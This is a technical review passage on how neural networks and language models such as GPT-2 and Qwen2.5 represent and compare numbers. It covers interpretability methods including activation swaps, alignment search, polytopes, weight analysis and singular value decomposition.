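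Swapping even a single direction between two hidden states can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Suppose one hidden coordinate records a number's size but no later layer reads it. A second coordinate would change the answer if it moved, but it is zero for every input. Replacing the whole base state, (2, 0), with the source state, (9, 0), leaves the answer unchanged. Swapping only along (1, 1)/√2 gives (5.5, 3.5), which moves the second coordinate to a value no input produces and may change the answer. If it does, a researcher would conclude that this direction carries the number, although the network never uses it that way.

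Comparison with the whole state exposes the problem in this example, because the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 would move the second coordinate by −3.5 and cancel the effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in general that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. They found that, at most sites inside language models, alignment search with the usual cross-entropy loss produces a larger effect than the whole state does. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the search to match a target effect instead of rewarding ever larger ones. A learned direction whose effect exceeds that of the whole state is therefore no better evidence than one whose effect equals it.

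### End years in GPT-2

The first detailed study of how a language model compares two numbers was *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* by Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023). GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, is poor at arithmetic, so they chose a task that resembles ordinary text. The model had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is plausible.

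GPT-2's score was the total probability it gave to years after the war's start year minus the total it gave to earlier or equal ones. The score can range from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 reached 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. The probabilities rose sharply after the start year and faded 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars last longer.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. This method changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement activations from the same sentences with the last two digits of the start year changed to "01". A component that normally favors years after 32 then favors years after 01, which makes the model's answer worse if the component matters.

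The resulting circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 (GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0). The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs of layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of later years, and the MLP of layer 11 favors roughly the first 50 of them. The MLP of layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three MLPs.

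When only the connections in this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When the circuit received "01" and the rest of the model received the real year, the score fell to −36.6%. So the circuit is mostly sufficient for this task, and the rest of the model cannot replace it.

The neurons in the MLP of layer 10 compute "greater than" only in combination. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores over the possible end years, and its activation only scales that pattern, while the correct pattern shifts with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it. The comparator units described earlier compare two numbers that the network has already read, but here the sentence contains only one complete number, so the model scores a hundred possible second numbers at once.

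Hanna and colleagues also looked for a magnitude code. At the input to the layer 8 MLP, the first two principal components arranged the start years in order around a curve. To test whether the MLPs use this order, the researchers removed those components, which hardly affected the score. Removing all linearly decodable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The researchers write that their experiments "struggle to prove this causally", and they leave open whether the MLPs use an ordered scale or a memorized table.

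The circuit's behavior on other sentences fits either explanation. On price ranges, the original circuit alone recovered 88.9% of the model's performance. But the circuit was also active when a sentence said an event *ended* in 17YY and GPT-2 had to complete the *start* year after "17", and there GPT-2 wrongly predicted years later than 17YY. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model used different components and repeated YY.

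### Pushing along a number direction

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, came closer to showing that a magnitude code affects comparisons. They asked Llama 3 8B whether one person was born or died before another, and whether one place lay farther north than another. The questions did not include the numbers, so Llama had to recall them. A five-component partial least squares model, fitted to the activations at each name, predicted birth years, death years and latitudes with an R² above 0.8.

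They then added a multiple of the first component's direction to the activations at the second name and counted how many answers flipped. For birth and death years, this flipped clearly more answers than adding a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. For latitude, the difference from a random direction was small, but the model answered only 56% of those questions correctly even before the change.

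The result shows that the direction matters, but it is less specific than a swap because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted flips from yes to no and from no to yes alike. A push that makes the second person seem younger should change only the answers to questions in which that person was born first, whereas a push that merely confuses the model would flip answers both ways. The researchers note that they did not explore how much the results depend on the size of the push. The experiment does not address how the model compares the two values after recalling them.

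### From two directions to one answer

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, compares two numbers. The prompt contained one worked example and then asked for the maximum of two numbers, such as 99 and 61. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so the whole number is first available at its last digit, which the following paragraphs call the number's position.

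By layer 13, the activation at 99 encodes that number's size along a direction **u**, and the activation at 61, the second number, encodes its size along a direction **v**₂. The number activations together form a curve, much like those found in other models, but their projections on **u** give the numbers' order.

In layer 14, one attention head (number 14 of 28) operating at the second position attends to the first number, whatever its value. It reads the size of 99 and writes it into the residual stream at the position of 61, along a new direction **v**₁. The stream there then contains

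**x** = *f*₁(99) **v**₁ + *f*₂(61) **v**₂,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the scales on which the model encodes the two numbers.

The change from **u** to **v**₁ matters because **u** is closer in direction to **v**₂ than **v**₁ is. If the head added the first number along **v**₂, the stream would hold only a sum, and 99 and 61 would look the same as 61 and 99. Because **v**₁ and **v**₂ are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.08), every pair of numbers gets its own point in a plane. A single line in this plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from those whose second number is larger.

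At this stage the layer stores two magnitude codes, which the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 turn into a relation code. Qwen's neurons are more flexible than ReLU units because each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a gate that is close to zero for strongly negative values, and multiplies the results. For example, suppose a neuron's gate opens only when the second number, *b*, is below 50, and its other sum is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the first number. The neuron then compares the two numbers only within that range, and its output is positive for (40, 20), negative for (20, 40) and close to zero for (90, 70).

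Hindupur and colleagues identified six neurons in layer 14 that behave roughly like this. Some compare the numbers within a range, and others only detect that the numbers are in a particular range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine the outputs of the layer 14 neurons into comparators that work for all two-digit numbers. Their activity is positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise. The layer 15 neurons write to a single direction in the residual stream that carries the answer. It is unclear why the model first compares numbers within ranges, since one line through the plane already separates the two cases.

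Of the 37,888 neurons in these layers, these twelve ranked among the top 20 both when the first number changed and when the second did. To confirm that the comparison depends on them, the researchers swapped the two numbers' coordinates in the plane while holding the twelve neurons at the values they had without the swap. The swaps then had much less effect.

### Results of the swaps

The most informative test ran the model on 12 and 61, to which it normally answers 61, but replaced the component of its activations along **u** with the one from a run on 99 and 61. The model then answered 12 rather than 99, so it determines which position holds the larger number and passes on that position rather than the number's value. Later layers copy the digits from that position.

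The table gives the share of swaps that changed the answer in this way, judged by the first digit, over 400 new examples. The two runs differ in the first number in the first column of results, and in the second number in the second column. A dash marks a test that Hindupur and colleagues did not run.

| Swapped activations | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction **u** at the first number, layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
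| Whole state at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| Whole state at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Direction **v**₂ at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Direction **v**₁ in the head's output, layer 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| Plane of **v**₁ and **v**₂, before the layer 14 MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

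The third and seventh rows show when information about the first number reaches the second position. Copying the whole state at that position never transferred a change in the first number before layer 14, but did so 82.5% of the time after it. This agrees with El-Shangiti and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, pushes at the second name stopped having any effect around layer 16, just after the layers that compare numbers here.

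A side effect of the whole-state swaps supports the idea that the model copies digits from the position it selects. With 55 and 33 as the base and 55 and 70 as the source, swapping the whole state at the second number made the model answer 30. The first-digit token was still the 3 from 33, while the state at the last digit came from 70. At layer 13, accuracy for these swaps fell from 98.0% to 11.5% when the whole answer had to be right, while accuracy for the direction **v**₂ barely changed.

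### How strong the evidence is

The direction **u** has the most striking score but the weakest support. Swapping it changes the answer 94% of the time, while swapping the whole state that contains it does so only 7.2% of the time. Alignment search with a cross-entropy loss produced **u**, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found inflated effects with that combination. Hindupur and colleagues obtained almost the same direction from a second random start, with a cosine of 0.99, but a shortcut can be just as reproducible. The whole-state swap may have had little effect because the first digit has its own token, which the swap leaves unchanged. The table does not show whether this explains the gap or **u** is a shortcut.

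The evidence for the plane is stronger, partly because its scores of 81.0% and 94.8% are slightly below those of the whole state at the end of the same layer, not above them. The researchers also found the direction **v**₂ without rewarding any effect on the answer, since it is the first principal component of the activations. They had tried alignment search at that position too, but the direction it found partly encoded which number was larger instead of the second number itself.

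The answer direction generalizes only partly. The researchers fitted the version in the table to pairs of runs that differed in the first number, and it worked every time on those pairs. When the second number differed, it worked only 65.5% of the time. A direction that fully determined the answer should work equally well in both cases.

Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that alignment search can find shortcuts, and offer the copying head and the twelve neurons as independent evidence. The head's attention to the first number and the neurons' responses to ordinary pairs of numbers strengthen their case because neither depends on a learned direction. The freezing test still depends on a learned direction, since it measures how much of the effect of a swap in the plane remains.

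They also claim only that these components are sufficient to change the answer. To show that the components are necessary, they would have to remove them and find that the model can no longer compare numbers. The model might still succeed using other components, since language models often compensate when researchers disable a part of them.

The most important limitation is the range of numbers tested. All the swaps used numbers below 100 that were at least 10 apart, so comparing only the tens digits would always have given the right answer. Such pairs make up 3,240 of the 4,005 possible pairs, or 81%, but the remaining 19% are the difficult ones. The model correctly compares 51 with 52, for example, but the experiments did not use swaps to test how it does so. The plots of **u** and **v**₂ show a finer order than the tens digits alone would give, but the model may not use it, and it could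 have a separate mechanism for numbers with the same tens digit.

### Three numbers

With a third number, the comparison no longer fits in a single plane. Hindupur and colleagues found that the model makes a simpler comparison at each new number, computing whether it is the largest so far. For 40, 75 and 60, the result is yes at 75 and no at 60.

Two attention heads in layer 14 bring representations of the first two numbers to the position of the third, along separate directions, and the residual stream adds them to the representation of the third. Each triple of numbers is then a point in a three-dimensional space, and its location determines the activity of neurons that compare numbers within limited ranges. After layer 15, the yes-or-no result lies along a single direction.

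A "no" at 60 does not determine whether 40 or 75 is the maximum. The model also needs the result for 75, which it computed earlier, at that position, with the two-number procedure. Shortly before the model answers, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the maximum. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model may check the results from last to first and stop at the first "yes", but they did not test this.

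The evidence is weaker than for two numbers, because swaps of the first or second number rarely changed the model's answer. The researchers instead measured how far each swap moved the scores of the candidate answers, using

recovery = (*D*_swapped − *D*_base) / (*D*_source − *D*_base),

where *D* is the difference between the output scores of two candidates. Swaps can have a clear effect on this measure without being strong enough to change the answer. One likely reason is that the model works on the comparison at two positions, so a swap at one of them leaves the result at the other unchanged. In particular, changing the second number had little effect at the third position.

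### Quantities with units

Many comparisons in ordinary text involve quantities with units, like the durations that Cacioli's models failed to compare, and the quantity with the larger number may be the smaller one. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied such comparisons in seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

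One of their examples is 110 cm against 1.2 m. If *r* is the number and *s* the size of the unit, the correct answer depends on the sign of

(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂).

With base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the units contribute −2 − 0 = −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. In all the models, accuracy was high when this total was far from zero and fell sharply near zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than comparisons within one system.

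The models' errors on close quantities could be explained by unit conversion that is correct but imprecise. To test this, Sasaki and colleagues used simple linear models to predict how strongly each language model preferred one answer to the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact total above gave an R² of 0.69 over all examples but only 0.02 for quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Using only which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit gave 0.82 over all examples and 0.76 for the close ones.

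This is good evidence of a systematic bias. When two nearly equal quantities have different units, the one with the larger number must have the smaller unit. The high R² for these pairs therefore means the model's preference depends mostly on which side has the larger unit or number, even though this doesn't determine which quantity is larger. Imprecise conversion alone would make the errors less predictable.

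The researchers then used alignment search to look for the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units as separate variables. Swapping these variables worked best at the last token of the second unit, much as Qwen2.5 compares plain numbers at the second number's position. These swaps matched the predictions more often than swaps based on the two converted quantities, although both did better than chance.

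The swaps suggest that the models compare number with number and unit with unit before combining the results, instead of first converting both quantities to a common unit. Sasaki and colleagues interpret the swaps as further support for heuristics, but they are weaker evidence for that, because the algorithm tested adds the two differences and checks the sign of the sum, which is the correct rule and not a heuristic. The search could also use 1,024 dimensions, compared with one or two for Hindupur and colleagues, which left more room for shortcuts.

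## Recovering the relation from weights and biases

Probes and swaps both require running a network on chosen inputs. But a network's weights and biases determine its output for every input, so it should be possible to find the relation in them directly. This took only a little algebra for the comparison networks of Shultz and colleagues, which had no hidden layer, and it takes a few more steps for networks that have one.

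### Reading two hidden units

Suppose a network receives two integers, *a* and *b*, and has two hidden ReLU units. Unit 1 has weights of 2 on *a* and −2 on *b*, with a bias of −1. Unit 2 has weights of −1 on *a* and 1 on *b*, with a bias of 0. The output is unit 1's activation minus twice unit 2's activation.

Unit 1's weights are equal and opposite, so its weighted sum, 2(*a* − *b*) − 1, depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. The threshold is the negative of the bias divided by the weight on *a*, which is 0.5. Because the weight on *a* is positive, the unit is active when *a* − *b* is above 0.5. For integers, this is the same as *a* > *b*, as it would be for any threshold from 0 up to but not including 1. For decimals, the exact threshold matters. Unit 1 would stay inactive for *a* = 3.3 and *b* = 3, even though *a* is greater. Unit 2 has a threshold of 0 and a negative weight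 on *a*, so it is active when *a* < *b*.

The sign of each outgoing weight determines which answer a unit supports. Unit 1 raises the output and unit 2 lowers it, so a positive output means "greater" and a negative one means "less".

| Input (*a*, *b*) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| (2, 5) | 0 | 3 | −6 |

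With both outgoing signs reversed, the same hidden units would produce a positive output for "less".

A unit with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias looks similar but compares 2*a* with *b*. It is active for (3, 5), because 6 is greater than 5. Any pair of weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ splits into a part that depends on the difference and a part that depends on the sum:

*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* = ½(*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*a* − *b*) + ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂)(*a* + *b*).

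For weights of 2 and −1, the coefficients are 1.5 on the difference and 0.5 on the sum. The comparison is pure only when the coefficient on the sum is zero.

When trained weights do not quite cancel, this split shows where errors begin. If we ignore biases, the representative network of Shultz and colleagues picks the left number when 2.4*a* − 2.19*b* is positive, which equals 2.295(*a* − *b*) + 0.105(*a* + *b*). When *b* is 1 more than *a*, the answer is right only if *a* + *b* is below about 21.9. The network should therefore compare 10 and 11 correctly but fail on 11 and 12.

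### Polytopes

The boundaries of a layer's ReLU units divide the input space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. The same units are active throughout a polytope, so the network computes a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant there. In the example above, the parallel boundaries *a* − *b* = 0.5 and *a* − *b* = 0 divide the input space into three strips. The output is 2*a* − 2*b* − 1 where unit 1 is active, 2*a* − 2*b* where unit 2 is active, and zero in between.

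Comparators produce unusually few polytopes. Ten units with two inputs can divide the plane into as many as 56 polytopes, but if all ten depend only on *a* − *b*, their boundaries are parallel and divide it into at most 11.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed groups of neighboring polytopes as the basic units of meaning in a network. Adjacent polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron, so the network usually transforms their inputs similarly. Each polytope has a "spline code", a list with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The three strips in the example have the codes 10, 00 and 01.

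Whether a spline code reveals an order depends on how the layer encodes it. A comparator layer encodes the relation itself, so its spline code is enough to determine which number is larger. The copying layer described earlier encodes the magnitudes. Its spline code is 11 for every pair of positive numbers, so the code doesn't show which is larger, although the next layer can still compare the two numbers.

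Black and colleagues tested three predictions by running an image classifier and GPT-2, so their evidence does not come from parameters alone. They found that clusters of similar activations mostly had a single meaning, even after they reduced the activations to spline codes. They also found that polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference was absent in an untrained network and was larger in later layers.

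The third prediction was that scaling an activation vector up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. This was only partly right, because the class often changed at large scales, where boundaries were sparse.

Black and colleagues also found many directions that had a single meaning across polytopes, which weakens the case for replacing directions with polytopes. They were unsure whether the benefits of the polytope view outweighed its drawbacks. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers had no way to break the description into features that people could understand separately.

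### Curves in plotted weights

A plot of a network's weights can look like the function the network has learned if the input code is suitable. Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova (2019) demonstrated this in *Numerical Discrimination of the Generalisation Model from Learnt Weights in Neural Networks*. They represented a number from 0 to 10 as a position along a row of 100 input units, whose activities always add up to 1. The number 5, for example, falls midway between two units, so each has an activity of 0.5.

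A single layer with no activation function was trained to compute *y* = *x* sin *x*. Its plotted weights traced the curve of this function, apart from a constant offset that the bias canceled. If only one input unit is active, the output is that unit's weight plus the bias, so the weights are a table of the function's values, shifted by that offset.

The researchers then added a second input, *z*, that was always half of *x*, and changed the target to *z* sin *x*. The weights for *z* traced the same curve as those for *x*, compressed into half as many units, so they inferred that *z* = *x*/2. A third input, *v* = *z* + 4, produced the same curve as *z* but shifted by 4, which they interpreted as addition.

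These inferences concern how the inputs were related in the training data, not what the layer computes. A single layer like this one can only add a contribution from *x* to a contribution from *z*, so it could not compute *z* sin *x* if *x* and *z* varied independently. It succeeded because either input alone determined the answer.

Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova's plots would also suit greater-than, which they did not test. In a layer that compares *a* with *b*, the weights should rise along the units for *a* and fall along the units for *b*, like the learned ranks r(*n*) and −r(*n*) described earlier. The two curves should be mirror images, apart from a constant. If the curve for *b* were squeezed into half as many units, the layer would be comparing *a* with 2*b*.

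### Boolean formulas from signs

When inputs are binary, the signs of the weights can be enough to recover what a network computes. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) showed this for Boolean formulas in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. They call the scheme they found feature channel coding.

A simple case is a network that has to detect "x3 and x6". Both inputs connect to neurons 4 and 10 with a weight of 1, and each neuron has a bias of −1. Both neurons compute ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. These two neurons are the code for the feature. Other features have their own sets of neurons, and the sets can overlap. Overlaps add noise, but the features remain distinguishable if any two of them share few neurons.

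To see whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output. The formula joined eight "and" clauses with "or", and each variable appeared in one clause. They could see little in the raw weight matrix, so they put the columns for variables in the same clause side by side and kept only the hidden units with positive outgoing weights. In every pair, the two columns were almost identical. For example, x3 and x11, which formed a clause, both had positive weights to units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The variables x3 and x4, which belonged to different clauses, shared only units 0 and 4.

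Adler and colleagues call these hidden units positive witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is true. Negative witnesses have negative outgoing weights. Their incoming weights from the two variables in a clause tend to have opposite signs, so they respond when one variable is on and the other is off.

Sorting the columns required knowing the formula, so the researchers also tried to recover it from the first layer's weights. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each column with the one it correlated with most. Absolute values help because the weights of paired variables have the same sign at positive witnesses and opposite signs at negative ones. This recovered the pairs almost perfectly whenever the network had seen enough data to generalize well. The method assumes that the formula consists of pairs, which still leaves 2,027,025 ways to pair 16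 variables.

In a harder task, the network had 128 inputs and had to detect four consecutive 1s. The researchers read a code for each position from the signs, then tried to detect the pattern from the activity of the positive witnesses alone. This method missed 7.7% of the positive cases and gave false alarms on 6.8% of the negative ones, compared with 1.7% and 0.7% for the full network. The codes therefore captured most, but not all, of the computation.

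### Where the coding breaks down

To find the limits of feature channel coding, Adler and colleagues increased the number of clauses in networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units. Each clause now had four variables. Training errors began to accumulate when there were about as many clauses as hidden units.

Their explanation is a counting argument. A positive witness codes for a clause if its weights on all four variables are positive. About half the hidden units are positive witnesses, and about half of each one's weights are positive. With *j* hidden units and ℓ inputs, this gives *j*ℓ/4 positive weights. Each coding unit uses four of them, so *k* clauses can have an average of about

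*j*ℓ / (16*k*)

coding units each. With 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 32 clauses, the average is 2, which is close to what the trained networks reached. Errors appeared when it fell below about 1.5 to 2. Adler and colleagues say the networks had no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit.

The match between the number of clauses and the number of hidden units is partly a coincidence of the setup. With 32 inputs, the average is 2*j*/*k*, which reaches 2 when *k* = *j*. With 64 inputs and the same threshold, the breakdown would, by the same calculation, come at twice as many clauses as hidden units.

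### From Boolean formulas to order

Part of this method also works for ordered relations. A negative witness with weights of 1 and −1 on the binary inputs x3 and x11 computes ReLU(x3 − x11), so it compares two single bits. Looking for incoming weights with opposite signs and then checking the sign of the outgoing weight is therefore a sensible way to find candidate comparators.

However, signs alone cannot confirm what those units compare. Units with weights of (2, −2) and (2, −1) have the same signs but compute different relations. The problem is worse for numbers written in binary. A unit can compare two three-bit numbers using weights of 4, 2 and 1 for one number and their negatives for the other. If every weight kept its sign but had a size of 1, the unit would instead compare how many ones each number contains. It would then rank 011 (3) above 100 (4).

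Imprecise weights also work with Boolean inputs, because each input is either 0 or 1, leaving a gap where the threshold can move. With plain numbers, imprecise weights eventually cause errors like the one on 11 and 12.

Thermometer coding represents the number 6 by turning on units 1 to 6. With this code, *a* > *b* becomes a Boolean formula that is true if some unit is on for *a* and off for *b*. For the digits 1 to 9, the formula has eight clauses, each with two variables, one of them negated. Adler and colleagues found that networks can code for clauses with a negated variable. But a network could also give all the units for *a* the same positive weight and all the units for *b* the same negative weight. The eight clauses would then not appear in the columns, so matching the columns could not recover the formula.

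### Different weights, same function

Even a complete reading of the weights describes only one of many networks that compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. The units in a layer of 16 can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. In Wiles's network, for example, units 2 and 4 shared a variable, but their positions in the layer have no significance.

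Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, Unit 1 could have incoming weights of 20 and −20, a bias of −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Its threshold would still be 0.5, its incoming weights would still have a ratio of −1, and its outgoing weight would still be positive. The relation can be read from these three properties, but the size of an incoming weight means little by itself.

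*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes two further changes. One duplicates a hidden unit and halves the outgoing weight of both copies. The other adds a unit with arbitrary incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Such a unit could look like a perfect comparator but have no effect on any answer.

Layers without a nonlinearity between them allow much more freedom. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after a linear hidden layer, the output depends only on their product. For any invertible matrix Q,

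W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁).

Suppose one network has two linear hidden units that copy *a* and *b*, with output weights of 1 and −1. Another network could have hidden units that compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, with output weights of 0 and 1. Both networks output *a* − *b*, so the function a network computes does not determine whether a hidden unit represents a number or a difference.

Braun and colleagues worked out every optimal solution for networks with one linear hidden layer. Many of these solutions allow almost any arrangement of the hidden representations. For a network that linked items to their positions in a hierarchy, the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. In a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, they arranged the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing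 the predicted class of any training image.

Ordinary training seldom produces hidden similarities as arbitrary as those in these examples. Before the researchers altered the digit network, its hidden similarities reflected the classes. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the parameters favors solutions of this kind, while robustness to noise in the inputs does not. In linear networks, the expected error from parameter noise grows with the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 computes the same output as a unit whose weights are both 1. For inputs of size 1, the two squares add up to 100.01 for the first unit and 2 for the second.

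In the solutions most robust to parameter noise, the training data determine all the similarities between hidden representations, so these solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden space. Such changes preserve the order of points along a line, up to direction, but they can turn the line to any angle, so the order need not appear in any single unit.

### Singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds directions in a weight matrix without relying on individual units. It writes the matrix as a sum of patterns,

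M = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern projects the input onto a direction **v**, multiplies the result by a strength σ (the singular value), and sends it along an output direction **u**. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions.

The incoming weights of the two-unit example, (2, −2) and (−1, 1), form a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, about 3.16, whose input direction is (1, −1)/√2. The layer therefore responds only to *a* − *b*. If unit 1 had weights of 2 and −1, the singular values would be 2.62 and 0.38, and the layer would also respond to the sum. The thresholds depend on the biases, which this calculation leaves out.

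The weights of a linear hidden layer are fixed only up to an invertible matrix Q, which is close to a rotation if training starts from small weights. The product W₂W₁ is the same for every Q, so it can be decomposed instead. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used SVD to analyze what such networks learn about items and their properties. With a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as the items, one singular vector was positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants.

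This example is categorical, but the same mathematics can produce a ranking. Suppose each digit from 1 to 9 has its own input unit, and the network must output the digit's thermometer code. The strongest pattern gives digit *n* a value proportional to sin(π*n*/19), which rises from 1 to 9. This order comes from the output code, because the inputs have no order. This pattern is about three times as strong as the next one, and according to Saxe and colleagues, networks learn stronger patterns sooner. The values are closer together at the high end, where the gap between 8 and 9 is about a sixth of the gap between 1 and 2.

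### An order in a transformer's weights

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a learned order in the weights of small transformers. The models had one attention head and no MLP, and they had to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy across 151 training runs was 99.92%.

Multiplying the embedding, query and key matrices gives a 64 × 64 table of how strongly the last number in the sequence attends to each possible number. One pattern dominated this table, with a singular value about 620 times the next largest. In this pattern, the head's attention rose steadily with the size of the number receiving it and barely depended on the last number. Multiplying the other matrices showed that the head mostly copies the numbers it attends to.

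The model compares numbers using a magnitude code in its weights and the softmax that turns attention scores into shares. It has no separate comparator units. On average, the score rises by 1.236 from one number to the next, which multiplies the attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44. For the sequence 50, 50, 50, 51, the number 51 gets 3.44/6.44, or 53%, of the attention, while the three 50s share 47%. If the head copies all numbers equally strongly, any factor below 3 would make the model answer 50.

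Gross and colleagues also used the weights to prove minimum levels of accuracy for the model. Testing every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. A proof that split the model into its attention and copying parts needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average. Shorter proofs that relied more on the simple description guaranteed only 61% to 70%. That description leaves out many small, apparently random parts of the weights, whose combined effect must be assumed to be the worst possible for the proof to hold. The ordered pattern can therefore be a good explanation of how the model works but not be enough to guarantee its accuracy.

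In larger models, the strongest patterns are not necessarily the relevant ones. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to the weight matrices of GPT-2 small, with the biases added as an extra row or column. They then learned which singular directions mattered for each of three tasks, including the end-year task that Hanna and colleagues had studied.

On that task, they kept about 5% of the directions and fed activations from altered inputs to the rest. The exact-match score was 0.33, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 on the other two tasks, involving names and pronouns. The task itself may partly explain the low score, since many end years are plausible and a small change can alter which one is most likely. The selected directions preserved the model's predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values did.

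Ahmad and colleagues needed example sentences to select the directions, so they did not recover the relation from weights alone. They also acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful steps in a computation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses weight decomposition more cautiously, as one of five separate analyses of each model component. It resolves disagreements between the analyses before testing the resulting description.

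### Units with mixed inputs

The weights in the two-unit example were easy to interpret because the inputs were *a* and *b*. Deeper units receive mixtures of earlier quantities, so their weights can be misleading.

Suppose the inputs to a layer are *p* = *a* + *b* and *q* = *a* − *b*. A unit with weights of 0 on *p* and 2 on *q*, and a bias of −1, has a weighted sum of 2*a* − 2*b* − 1, the same as unit 1's, even though it ignores *p*. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 computes (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which doesn't depend on *a*, even though its weights look like a comparator's. The weights on the original numbers are the product of the layer's weight matrix and the matrix that produced *p* and *q*.

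Adler and colleagues tested this on trained networks by mixing the binary inputs before the first layer. They used either a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 up to scaling, or a random symmetric matrix. In both cases, the first layer's weights looked random, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix revealed the usual codes. In the Hadamard network, one neuron had its largest raw weights in columns 2 and 15, but the multiplication showed that it helped code for "x2 and x12" and "x0 and x9".

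This works for the first layer because nothing nonlinear comes between the mixing matrix and the weights. Beyond the first ReLU, multiplying matrices is no longer enough. Adler and colleagues propose working forward one layer at a time, using the codes found in each layer to determine the input directions of the next. They have no general method for this and call it a significant challenge.

They suggest that directions learned from activations could fill the gap. To read Qwen's comparator neurons, researchers likewise had to first find the directions that encoded the two numbers. The dot product of a neuron's incoming weights with each direction gives the neuron's effective weight on that number. This is simplest when the directions are perpendicular, and harder when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

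## When several quantities share dimensions

A hidden layer usually encodes many properties of an item at once, so an analyst studying one property has to separate it from the rest. This can go wrong because two properties have overlapping directions, each unit responds to several properties, the properties are correlated in the data, or the network spreads one ordered property over many units. These problems can look alike, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

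### How a small leak reverses an order

Suppose a layer with two hidden units encodes an item's size along **u** = (1, 0) and its age along **w** = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Item A has size 3 and age 0, so its hidden point is (3, 0). Item B has size 2 and age 5, so its point is 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Projecting on **u** gives 3 for A and 5 for B, so B appears larger even though A is. This happens because B's age adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to its projection, which exceeds the real size difference of 1.

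A leak of this kind does less harm to a yes-or-no property. If the property's value is always 0 or 10 and the threshold is 5, a leak of 3 never changes the answer. But two items can be arbitrarily close in size, and the closer they are, the smaller the leak needed to reverse their order. The leak can reverse two items only if they differ in age, because items of the same age receive the same leak.

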